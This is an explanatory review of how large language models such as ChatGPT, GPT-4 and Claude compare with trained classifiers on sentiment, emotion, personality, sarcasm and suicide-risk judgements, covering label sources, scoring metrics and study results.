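# How well large language models judge sentiment, emotion, personality and suicide risk from text

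## The tasks, the tests and the scores

Affective computing is the study of systems that recognise, interpret or express human feelings, traits and mental states. The field dates from 1995, when Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion", a definition she repeated in her retrospective *Affective Computing* (2010). Early systems relied mainly on bodily signals. *Emotions in the Loop* (Hegde and Jayalath, 2025) traces the field's beginnings to sensors for signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, and retells Picard's example of a piano-teaching program that slows down when it detects a frustrated pupil. Systems can also use written text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now recognise emotions, write empathetic replies and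 screen for mental illness, according to *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Four judgements about text recur in this research: sentiment, emotion, personality and suicide risk. Sentiment is the attitude a text expresses, and most tests offer two or three answers: positive, negative and sometimes neutral. "The battery died within a week and nobody answered my emails" is negative. Emotion is the particular feeling a text expresses. "They read out my name and I had to sit down" might express joy, surprise or relief, so labelling it "positive" doesn't identify the emotion.

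Personality consists of lasting traits, whereas sentiment and emotion can change from one message to the next. Most researchers describe it with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. "I had the whole trip planned by March, with a spreadsheet for the trains" could indicate high conscientiousness, though one sentence is weak evidence for a trait. Suicide risk covers two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether someone is having thoughts of ending their life, which clinicians call suicidal ideation. A person who writes "I can't see a reason to be here next year" may be having such thoughts. The second is whether that person will later attempt suicide or die by it.

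For years, researchers trained a specialist classifier for each of these judgements, usually a smaller model that learns a single task from labelled examples. A general-purpose model can follow written instructions without such training, and in early 2023 researchers began to ask whether ChatGPT could do the same tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using a model to measure people from two other uses described in similar terms: having a model play a person with a given profile, and giving the model itself a personality questionnaire, the results of which are not evidence that it can judge other people's personalities.

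### Where the labels come from

Each text in a dataset has a label, which is the answer that counts as correct. The label can come from a reader, the writer, or something that happened later.

Readers supply most labels for sentiment and emotion. Crowd workers or members of a research team each pick an answer from a list, and the majority answer usually becomes the label. Personality labels can also come from observers. For the First Impressions dataset, people watched pairs of 15-second videos and decided which speaker ranked higher on each Big Five trait, and a statistical model turned these comparisons into scores between 0 and 1. A language model that gets only the transcript has to reproduce impressions that people formed partly from faces and voices.

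Writers can report on themselves by simply ticking the emotions in a post or by filling in a full questionnaire. Hegde and Jayalath describe a set of recorded Hindi conversations whose speakers rated their own personalities, so the labels for the five traits are self-reports, unlike those in First Impressions. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, list several problems with questionnaires: people have limited insight into themselves, some tend to answer yes (or no) to everything, and depression scales may pick up general distress. For a disorder such as depression, they treat a structured interview by a clinician as the gold standard. The interview still relies on one person's judgement of another, but the clinician can ask questions, which someone labelling a tweet cannot do.

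Other labels record what the writer later did. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) uses people's posts to predict whether they later look for help. These labels do not depend on anyone's opinion of the text, but they take time to collect, and studying a rare outcome such as death by suicide requires a very large number of people.

The builders of many mental health datasets label a post by the forum it appeared in, or by a sentence such as "I was diagnosed with depression", without having someone read the post carefully or asking the writer. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) cautions that such a sentence is evidence of an act on social media, not of a verified diagnosis. Shani and Stade recommend checking these proxies against clinical data for at least some of the people in the dataset.

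### Why one label cannot stand in for another

Readers have only the text to judge from, so they can miss emotions that the writer felt. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), some messages that participants had marked as annoyed looked neutral to outside annotators. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each one from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Strangers then labelled the same posts from the same list. Averaged over the categories, strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race matched 29% of the writers' labels, and strangers who differed on at least two of those traits matched 24%.

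Exact matches are hard with 28 options, so those figures somewhat overstate the misunderstanding. But writers and readers disagreed even though the writers were asked which emotions the post expressed, not which ones they had privately felt. Adding more readers would not settle the disagreement, because ten strangers can agree on how a post comes across and all be wrong about the person who wrote it.

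A model's agreement with readers gives only a rough idea of its agreement with writers. Suppose readers and writers agree on 70% of a set of yes-or-no labels, and a model agrees with the readers on 80%. The model's agreement with the writers could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the model disagrees with the readers only where the writers also do, and 50% if it disagrees with the readers only where readers and writers agree. Finding the actual figure requires the writers' labels.

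Labels for suicide risk differ more in what they measure, and the difference matters more. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had expressed none at the earlier assessment. Among people who had expressed such thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average follow-up of nine years. The studies varied enormously and most followed psychiatric patients, so neither figure applies directly to forum posts. Still, a model that recognised every expressed suicidal thought without error would match its labels perfectly but predict deaths poorly. Recognising that someone is in distress now is useful even if it doesn't predict what happens later.

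### A test, step by step

In *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?*, Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023) ran one of the earliest tests of ChatGPT on these tasks.

The evaluation started with three public datasets: First Impressions for personality, a collection of tweets for sentiment, and Reddit posts for suicide risk. As a shortcut, the Reddit posts were labelled by forum. Posts from SuicideWatch and depression counted as positive, and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as negative. Each dataset has a training portion, a smaller development portion for adjusting settings, and a test portion withheld from the specialist classifiers until scoring. The test portions contained 509 transcripts, 359 tweets and 496 posts. With any public dataset, a chatbot's original training data may have included the test texts and their labels, and outsiders usually can't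 check.

The researchers entered each question into ChatGPT by hand, 25 to a conversation, so ChatGPT could see earlier texts and replies when it judged most of the texts. They asked for a "guess" because ChatGPT often answered direct questions by saying it had too little information. They asked it to answer low or high for each personality trait and yes or no for suicide risk. For sentiment, the prompt offered "neutral" as a choice, although the researchers had removed all the tweets labelled neutral.

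A chatbot replies in free text, which researchers have to turn into a label. ChatGPT wrote "Openness: Low" in one reply and "Low in Openness" in another, sometimes with an introductory sentence, so Amin and colleagues used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to extract the answers. Refusals are harder to handle. Researchers can count them as errors, leave them out or ask again, and each choice gives a different score.

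The last step is to compare the model's answers with the labels, and then with answers from other systems or human raters. Amin and colleagues trained three specialist models on the training portions of the datasets. The strongest was built on RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards. The other two used averaged word vectors and word counts, respectively. To check whether a gap between two systems could be due to chance, they used a permutation test, which randomly swaps the systems' answers many times and counts how often a gap that large appears. Li, Zhou and colleagues instead compared chatbots with human annotators, giving both the same screenshots and matching instructions.

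### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

A model's score also depends on how much help it gets before it answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is the source of the standard terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot". In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction and the text to judge. In a few-shot test, it also contains a few worked examples, such as four posts with their correct labels. Fine-tuning, unlike either of these, changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model trains further on labelled examples, often thousands, until its answers fit that dataset better.

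Amin and colleagues tested ChatGPT zero-shot, while the RoBERTa specialist was trained on about 1.4 million labelled tweets. The comparison is fair for choosing a tool to classify more tweets of the same kind. It is less fair as a measure of understanding, because a trained classifier also learns patterns specific to its dataset. On the Reddit posts, a classifier could do well partly by learning what teenagers write about, which would not help with a different group of people. Few-shot examples also convey some of these patterns, such as whether a mild complaint counts as negative.

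### The scores

Suppose that 10 out of 100 texts show risk. One model answers "no" to everything. Another flags 20 texts and is right about 8 of them. All the usual scores are calculated from four counts: true positives (TP), the risky texts a model flags; false negatives (FN), the risky texts it misses; false positives (FP), the harmless texts it flags; and true negatives (TN), the harmless texts it doesn't flag. The first model has 0 TP, 10 FN, 0 FP and 90 TN. The second has 8 TP, 2 FN, 12 FP and 78 TN.

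| Score | Formula | Always "no" | Flags 20, right on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 90% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 87% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 40% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 53% |
| Unweighted average recall (UAR), two classes | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 83% |
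| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | 0 | 0.46 |

When one answer is much more common than the rest, a model that always gives that answer can rank first on accuracy even though it is useless. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) calls this the accuracy paradox.

UAR removes that advantage by averaging the share of correct answers in each class, so ten risky texts count as much as ninety harmless ones. A model that ignores the text scores 50% on average with two classes and 25% with four. *The ACM Multimedia 2023 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (2023) explains that the organisers of a series of speech analysis contests have used UAR since 2009 for this reason. Papers on text often call it macro recall or balanced accuracy.

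F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. It leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class counts as positive. If "no risk" is the positive class, the model that always answers "no" has an F1 of 95%. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the classes, is only 47% for that model. Readers should still check which formula was used, because Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two calculations called "macro F1", and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

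Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportions of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. In the second model's case, 20% of its answers and 10% of the answer key's are yes, so by chance both would be yes for 2% of the texts and both no for 72%. Pe is therefore 0.74. Po is 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because kappa doesn't depend on either rater being correct, researchers also use it to measure agreement between two human readers, and that figure is a sensible benchmark for a model on the same texts.

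Precision, F1 and kappa change with the share of true cases, even if the model's error rates on cases and non-cases stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between populations. A precision of 40% on a test set where one text in ten shows risk is a poor guide to precision on a platform where far fewer do.

When the labels are numbers, such as questionnaire scores for neuroticism, researchers usually report a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with the labels. A model that rated every writer exactly one point too high for neuroticism would still have a correlation of 1.

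## The first comparisons of ChatGPT with specialist classifiers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By March 2023, Amin and colleagues had compared it with trained classifiers on personality, sentiment and suicide risk. They used the version of 30 January 2023, which accepted only typed questions, about 25 to 35 an hour, so their test sets were small.

The researchers needed some trial and error to get ChatGPT to guess. "Can you guess" didn't help, because ChatGPT could answer that it couldn't. They settled on "What is your guess" and added that the answer didn't have to be correct. Their scores therefore measure forced guesses. Declining to judge a stranger's openness from 15 seconds of speech might be sensible, but the scoring didn't allow for it.

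The strongest of the three specialist classifiers was a small neural network trained on the 768 numbers that RoBERTa, with its weights fixed, produced for each text. Fine-tuning RoBERTa itself often works better, so the comparison may understate how well specialist classifiers could perform in 2023. The simplest, bag-of-words, used counts of the 10,000 most common words in the training texts and ignored word order. The table gives accuracy and unweighted average recall (UAR) in per cent, next to the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

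| Task | Always the commoner label | ChatGPT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | Bag-of-words accuracy | ChatGPT UAR | RoBERTa UAR | Bag-of-words UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50.7 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| Suicide risk | 66.7 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 90.9 |
| Openness | 65.4 | 46.6 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 56.2 | 57.4 | 63.7 | 55.6 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
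| Extraversion | 58.0 | 55.2 | 66.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 |
| Agreeableness | 66.8 | 44.8 | 67.4 | 58.5 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| Neuroticism | 53.8 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 56.0 | 49.1 | 61.2 | 55.8 |

On sentiment, ChatGPT classified only two more of the 359 tweets correctly than RoBERTa did. With so few tweets, a score of 85.5% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the result is a tie. That is still striking for a system with no special training for the task.

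On suicide risk, ChatGPT made 36 errors and RoBERTa made 13. The accuracy and UAR figures together imply that ChatGPT missed 22 of the 165 posts labelled as showing risk, while RoBERTa missed 4. The bag-of-words model had the same accuracy as ChatGPT, so vocabulary alone must be enough to sort most of these posts by forum.

### What RoBERTa's lead on personality amounts to

RoBERTa was more accurate than ChatGPT on all five personality traits, by 6 to 23 percentage points. The two widest gaps, on openness and agreeableness, provide almost no evidence about which model judges personality better.

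Of the 509 speakers, 333 had the label "high" for openness, so answering "high" every time would score 65.4%. RoBERTa scored 66.0%, or three more correct answers. That score and its UAR of 50.9% are only possible together if it answered "high" for 506 transcripts and "low" for three. ChatGPT answered "high" for about 39% of the speakers in each group. Neither system could tell the two groups apart. RoBERTa scored 19 points higher than ChatGPT because it had learned which answer was more common.

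Amin and colleagues trained the specialists to predict each speaker's First Impressions score, then counted anything above 0.5 as "high". They trained RoBERTa's network to minimise its average absolute error. If a network predicts the same score for everyone, that error is lowest when the score is the median. About two thirds of the openness scores are above 0.5, so the median is too. A network that learns nothing useful from the transcripts will therefore predict a score above 0.5 for nearly everyone. ChatGPT had no information about where the researchers had put the cut-off or how many speakers fell on each side of it.

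Agreeableness follows the same pattern. RoBERTa's accuracy was 67.4%, against 66.8% for always giving the same answer, and it identified only 10 of the 169 speakers labelled low. On conscientiousness, RoBERTa found some signal, with a UAR of 60.8%, but ChatGPT's 57.7% was close enough for chance to explain the difference. RoBERTa led by 8 points of UAR on extraversion and 12 on neuroticism, and in a permutation test, gaps that large had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. Even on those two traits, RoBERTa was wrong about more than a third of the speakers.

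The paper also wrongly concludes that ChatGPT did not differ significantly from bag-of-words "in almost all cases". In the paper's own tests, bag-of-words was significantly more accurate in three of the seven comparisons (openness, agreeableness and neuroticism), and its UAR was significantly higher on agreeableness and neuroticism. The paper ranks ChatGPT below all three specialists on every trait, but ChatGPT beat bag-of-words on conscientiousness and tied with it in accuracy on extraversion. Where the tests found no significant difference, a sample of a few hundred texts was too small to show that the two systems were equally good.

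### Thirteen tasks and a new way to test ratings

By August, OpenAI had opened a programming interface, which made larger tests possible. In *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on 13 tasks. Each prompt told the model to act as an expert, defined the task and prohibited explanation or hedging. The researchers compared the answers with those of two trained neural networks. One used RoBERTa's numerical representation of the text. The other learned from scratch, using only the 2,000 most common words in the training data.

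Several of the datasets had numerical labels, such as how angry a tweet is on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot asked for such a number might use the scale differently from the original raters, giving 0.7 where they would give 0.5. So the researchers showed the model two texts at a time and asked which expressed more anger, then checked the answer against the order of the labels.

Comparing every pair of the 365 posts in the test set for ranking sentiment would have taken 66,430 comparisons, so the researchers sampled four pairs per post, or 1,460 in total. Each post appeared in eight comparisons on average. They chose the pairs with an algorithm for "small-world" networks, in which a short chain connects any two members even though the total number of links is modest.

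Guessing scores about 50% on this test. If a model gets a share *p* of the pairs right and no labels tie, then 2*p* − 1 is Kendall's tau, a standard correlation between two rankings, so 75% correct corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The test doesn't penalize a model for rating everything too high, which is useful when only the order matters. It also counts misordering two nearly identical tweets as heavily as placing a mild complaint above a furious one. Amin and colleagues outlined a way to turn comparisons back into ratings, by comparing a new text with the middle item of a ranked list and repeating this in whichever half it belongs to, but they didn't test it.

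They took GPT-3.5's poor results on all five personality traits as evidence that the method works, because ChatGPT had also done badly on them in March. This is weak evidence, since a faulty method would also produce scores near 50%. The emotion results are more persuasive, because a faulty method would be unlikely to give several different systems scores well above 70%.

| Task (accuracy, per cent) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Common-word network | RoBERTa network |
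|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, positive or negative | 80.5 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 88.7 |
| Sentiment, pairs | 69.3 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| Emotion, pairs (mean of four emotions) | 74.3 | 76.6 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Toxicity, general | 87.4 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 85.2 |
| Suicide risk | 89.5 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 98.4 |
| Subjectivity | 59.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 95.6 |
| Sarcasm | 59.1 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 90.7 |
| Personality, pairs (mean of five traits) | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
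| Engagement, pairs | 51.9 | 54.2 | 71.0 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate at ranking sentiment, at ranking joy, anger and sadness, and at recognising toxic comments in general. RoBERTa was the most accurate at ranking fear. GPT-4's margins over RoBERTa were small, and the researchers tested significance only against GPT-3.5, so some of them may be due to chance.

The paper concludes that the chatbots are worse than RoBERTa at detecting particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats or insults. RoBERTa had higher accuracy than GPT-4 on four of the five kinds, but GPT-4 had higher UAR on four of the five, though twice by half a point or less. For threats, GPT-4's UAR was 91.5% and RoBERTa's was 87.4%. Most comments contain no threat, so a system that seldom reports one can still have high accuracy.

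The chatbots did worst on engagement, which meant picking which of two tweets about TED talks had more retweets. They were also weak on sarcasm and personality. Comparing pairs removes the cut-off that distorted the March personality results, and without it RoBERTa got 60.5% of the openness pairs and 58.1% of the agreeableness pairs right. A trained network can evidently extract a little information about both traits from the transcripts.

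A larger comparison from the same year found a different weakness, in tasks related to emotion. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*, sent ChatGPT more than 38,000 prompts covering 25 language tasks. For each task they calculated a loss, the gap between ChatGPT and the best specialist model as a percentage of the specialist's score. ChatGPT trailed on all 25. The loss averaged 25.5% overall, 12.8% on the 17 tasks unrelated to emotion and 52.6% on the eight related to it. GPT-4 did no better than ChatGPT on the two emotion-related tasks they tried it on.

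The form of the tasks explains much of the difference from the August results, where ranking emotions was among the chatbots' strengths. Five of the eight emotion-related tasks used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 possible labels. In three of those five, ChatGPT had to predict how a particular annotator had labelled a comment after seeing one to three of that person's earlier answers. Deciding which of two tweets is angrier requires much less knowledge of how a dataset's annotators used their categories. The three emotion-related tasks that didn't use GoEmotions had an average loss of 36%.

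Some of the loss also came from faulty labels. Kocoń and colleagues had a psychologist and a linguist review 100 disagreements between ChatGPT and the human labels in each of four datasets, and the reviewers could accept both answers. They accepted 73% of ChatGPT's answers and 61% of the human labels on GoEmotions, and 81% and 43% on comments labelled for unhealthy conversation. On tweet sentiment, they accepted more of the human labels (69%) than of ChatGPT's answers (55%). These percentages cover only the disputed texts, so they don't show that ChatGPT was better overall, but a specialist classifier that reproduced the disputed labels would have been marked correct for answers that the reviewers rejected.

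### Implicit signals or a learned rule

Amin and colleagues attribute the August pattern to how explicit the signal is in a text. They argue that the chatbots handle explicit signals, such as insults and expressions of grief, but struggle when a reader has to infer the signal, as with sarcasm, personality or a tweet's potential to attract retweets. They add that OpenAI's safety training probably helped with toxicity and other extremely negative messages.

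The explanation fits most of the table, but a large exception is subjectivity, the task of judging whether a sentence gives an opinion or a description. The paper counts it as implicit, yet GPT-4 scored 88% on it, 29 points above GPT-3.5. If subjectivity is implicit, then implicit signals were not a general barrier even in 2023. Engagement is also an awkward example, because retweets depend partly on who posted a tweet and how many followers they have, which a model can't infer from the words alone.

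A rival explanation is that the dataset-specific patterns a trained classifier learns can include traces of the rule that produced the labels. A chatbot given no examples has only the category's name and its ordinary meaning to go on, so only the specialist can follow a labelling rule that departs from that meaning.

The sarcasm dataset is a clear case of such a departure. According to *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (Misra, 2022), headlines from two sections of the satirical site The Onion count as sarcastic, and headlines from HuffPost count as not sarcastic. No reader judged any of them. Amin and colleagues used the first version, which has 26,709 headlines according to *Sarcasm Detection using Hybrid Neural Network* (2019). To do well, a classifier has to identify which publication ran a headline, and it can use house style or choice of subject as well as humour. The chatbots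 instead had to judge whether the headline was sarcastic, and a deadpan parody of a news story isn't sarcastic in the usual sense.

*Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) reports that a group at a 2023 summer school gave ChatGPT 100 headlines from this dataset. It got 43 of the 50 serious headlines right but only 28 of the 50 from The Onion. ChatGPT might have missed the jokes or applied a narrower idea of sarcasm, and either would produce this lopsided result. The group noticed that it failed to see the humor in a headline stating the obvious, which suggests that it missed at least some jokes.

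Misra found no clear difference between the two publications in headline length, sentiment or typical words. The network limited to 2,000 common words scored only 63%, so simple vocabulary isn't enough to identify the publication reliably. RoBERTa's 91% must depend on subtler cues, but the score doesn't show whether those cues are humour or house style.

The sentiment results are stronger evidence that RoBERTa learned the labelling rule, because it tied with ChatGPT in March and clearly beat it in August on tweets from the same collection. *A compression based framework for the detection of anomalies* (2019) describes the collection, Sentiment140. Its 1.6 million training tweets were labelled by their emoticons, and its 498 test tweets were labelled by hand. In March, Amin and colleagues tested on the hand-labelled tweets. In August they wanted a larger test set and took 2,500 tweets from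 the emoticon-labelled portion, so RoBERTa's test labels came from the same rule as its training labels. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.7%, although it had about a fourteenth as many training tweets as in March. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.5%, and GPT-4 also scored below RoBERTa.

Readers often label a tweet neutral even though its emoticon implies a sentiment. *The emojification of sentiment on social media* (2021) compared human and emoticon labels on 731 tweets and found 150 disagreements, 122 of them on tweets that people had called neutral. *Sentiment Expression via Emoticons on Social Media* (2015) found that in nearly half of the cases it examined, only the emoticon expressed a sentiment. The March test left out neutral tweets. The August test had no neutral label to identify them, and its prompt prohibited "neutral" as an answer. When a tweet's words express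 no sentiment, a chatbot has to guess, while a trained network may have learned which subjects tend to come with a smiling emoticon. The version of ChatGPT, the prompt and RoBERTa's network also changed between March and August, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of neutral tweets.

A cleaner experiment would keep the headlines but have readers who don't know the source label each one as sarcastic or not. Researchers would then score both systems against the new labels. RoBERTa's lead should shrink if it had mainly learned to recognise The Onion, while the chatbot should do as badly as before if it can't detect implied meaning. Researchers could also ask the chatbot which of the two publications ran each headline. A large improvement would mean that the original question had been the obstacle, unless the chatbot had memorised the headlines.

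Another approach is to test a trained classifier on a dataset with different labels. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, did this with four collections of sarcasm, though not with the headlines. A RoBERTa classifier trained on posts from debate forums had an F-score of 0.80 on other posts from the same collection, but between 0.39 and 0.54 on the other three. A similar classifier, BERT, relied on features peculiar to each collection, such as anger and swearing in the debate posts. So a high score on one dataset is poor evidence of a general ability to detect sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli attribute the drop mainly to real variety, since hostile sarcasm in a political argument differs from teasing between friends. If they are right, the classifier still isn't a general judge of sarcasm, but a failed transfer can't prove that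 it learned only an artefact of its dataset.

Results also depend on who labelled the text. Jang and Frassinelli had the writers and outside readers rate the same replies for sarcasm, and every classifier learned the readers' labels better than the writers'. *iSarcasm* (2019), a collection of 4,484 tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, was also hard for trained models. Sarcasm that readers recognise probably leaves more clues in the text.

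Training a general-purpose model on a dataset's labels tests whether its design limits its accuracy. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, used political comments from Reddit, half of them marked as sarcastic by their own writers with the tag "/s". Without training on the dataset, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) had an accuracy of 51% and an F1 of 67%, about the same as a system that always answers "yes". GPT-4, also untrained on the dataset, scored 70%, below the 77% of an earlier classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words. After fine-tuning, the base version of the same Llama 2 model reached 83.5%, about the average for human readers, which shows that the text contained useful information and that a model of this kind could learn to use it. The model could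 have improved by learning to recognise sarcasm, by learning which comments these particular users tag, or both.

Much lighter help also improved GPT-4's results. *SarcasmBench* (2024) gave it two labelled examples with each text, one sarcastic and one not, chosen for their similarity to the text. GPT-4 then beat RoBERTa on three of six datasets, with an F1 of 79.6% against 69.9% on one set of forum arguments. On the other three, it scored higher than it had without examples. Two examples can show a model what a dataset's labellers counted as sarcasm, but are unlikely to teach it to understand implied meaning.

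## Sentiment: whether a text is positive or negative, and about what

The early comparisons mostly tested models on polarity, a single label for a text's overall sentiment. Polarity works well for a text with one opinion, but "great food, slow service" has two. Labeling it positive or negative ignores one of them, and labeling it neutral suggests that the writer had no opinion. Some datasets offer a "mixed" label, which still doesn't identify what the writer liked.

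Aspect-based sentiment analysis links each opinion to its subject. In the most detailed version, a system finds four things for each opinion: the aspect term (the words for the thing being judged), the aspect category (a type from a fixed list), the opinion term (the words that express the judgement) and the polarity. By analysing thousands of reviews this way, a restaurant could learn that customers like its food but dislike the wait.

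Dimensional sentiment analysis replaces the polarity label with two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how calm or activated it is. "The service was slow" and "We waited an hour and I was furious" are both negative, but the second has higher arousal. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that combined dimensional and aspect-based analysis. Systems had to score each aspect from 1 to 9 for both valence and arousal, with 5 as the midpoint. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

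| Method | Answer for "great food, slow service" |
|---|---|
| Polarity | One label, and none fits well |
| Aspect-based | food, FOOD#QUALITY, "great", positive; service, SERVICE#GENERAL, "slow", negative |
| Valence and arousal for each aspect | food: valence 7.5, arousal 6.5; service: valence 3, arousal 5 |

### Why structured answers are harder to produce and to score

A polarity system picks from two or three labels, while an aspect-based system has to work out how many opinions there are, copy the right words for each, choose a category, and match each opinion to its target, so that "slow" is attached to the service and not the food. A system that got each of these four parts right 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right only about 66% of the time.

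Researchers usually count an answer as correct only if every part matches the label exactly. Suppose a system gives the opinion term for the service as "slow service" instead of "slow". The meaning is right, but the scoring counts the answer as both a false positive and a missed opinion. If the system's answer for the food is correct, its F1 is 50%.

Adding numbers complicates the scoring further. The competition's measure, continuous F1, mostly tests whether a system finds the right words. An answer gets no credit unless all its words and categories match the label. If they match, the credit is 1 − *d*/√128, where *d* is the distance between the predicted and labelled scores, √((difference in valence)² + (difference in arousal)²), and √128, about 11.3, is the largest distance the scales allow. Suppose the label for the service is valence 3 and arousal 5, and a system answers 7 and 5. It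 has mistaken a complaint for praise, but *d* is only 4, so it still gets 0.65 of a point. A system with perfect numbers but one extra word in the opinion term gets no credit.

*Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT and other general-purpose models with smaller trained models on 13 tasks and 26 datasets. The general-purpose models did well at judging whether a text was positive or negative but fell behind on aspect-based tasks, which require structured answers. When people checked those answers, they accepted some that exact matching had rejected, so the scoring exaggerated the gap, though it did not account for all of it.

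### One label per text in 2026

Telling whether an English film review is positive or negative is a nearly solved problem. In *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy on standard datasets rose from about 82% with early word-counting methods to 97–98% with large language models. Tests in other languages, and tests with a neutral label, make it easier to distinguish between systems.

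*NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tests sentiment analysis in Nepali on tweets by nine politicians and two journalists. Two annotators independently labelled 5,614 sentences, and the researchers kept 3,189 on whose polarity the two agreed. They fine-tuned nine language models on part of this set and compared them with five general-purpose models on 479 held-out sentences. The general-purpose models received instructions but no examples. The table gives the main models' scores in per cent.

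| Model | Macro F1, three labels | Accuracy, three labels | Macro F1, five points | Accuracy, five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.1 | 88.7 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 88.7 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| NepBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 86.3 |
| IndicBERTv2, fine-tuned | 86.7 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 74.5 |

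With three labels, Claude and NepBERTa effectively tied, even though Claude was given no labelled Nepali examples. Their accuracy was the same, and Claude's macro F1, the highest of any model tested, was 1.9 points above NepBERTa's (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.1).

The annotators and the models chose one of five sentiment labels, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive", or "don't know", which counted as an error for a model. If the annotators differed only in intensity, the researchers accepted either answer. Claude's macro F1 on the five sentiment labels was at least 10 points higher than every trained model's, and its leads over NepBERTa and IndicBERTv2 were statistically significant, but its accuracy was level with NepBERTa's.

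Both can be true because macro F1 gives every class equal weight, and the extreme classes were tiny. Only 14 training sentences were labelled solely "strongly negative", so the trained models had few examples to learn from. Claude recognised extremes better, which matters to anyone looking for the angriest messages. But the size of its lead is uncertain because only 7 test sentences were labelled solely "strongly negative" and 11 solely "strongly positive". Claude was also given 40 to 60 sentences at a time, while the other general-purpose models were given one, and comparing sentences may have helped it judge intensity.

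The specialist model's settings mattered more than the choice between Claude and a specialist. By default, the software that splits text for NepBERTa deletes many Nepali vowel signs. With that setting, NepBERTa scored 79.3% with three labels, and Claude would have appeared to win by 10 points. With the setting corrected, NepBERTa reached 83.3% after training on only 224 sentences.

*Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested models on 1,274 Turkish product reviews labelled positive, negative or neutral. BERTurk, a Turkish language model fine-tuned on about 5,000 other reviews from the same collection, had an accuracy of 83.7%. The best general-purpose model that answered every question, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, scored 77.3% without examples. Most of the gap came from neutral reviews, of which BERTurk labelled 61% correctly and Qwen3 labelled 31% correctly. Llama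 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, labelled 70% of the neutral reviews as positive.

When the researchers removed the neutral reviews, Qwen3 scored 90.8% and BERTurk 90.4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to BERTurk, which could still answer "neutral" and was marked wrong whenever it did. When it answered "positive" or "negative" on these reviews, it was right 99.3% of the time.

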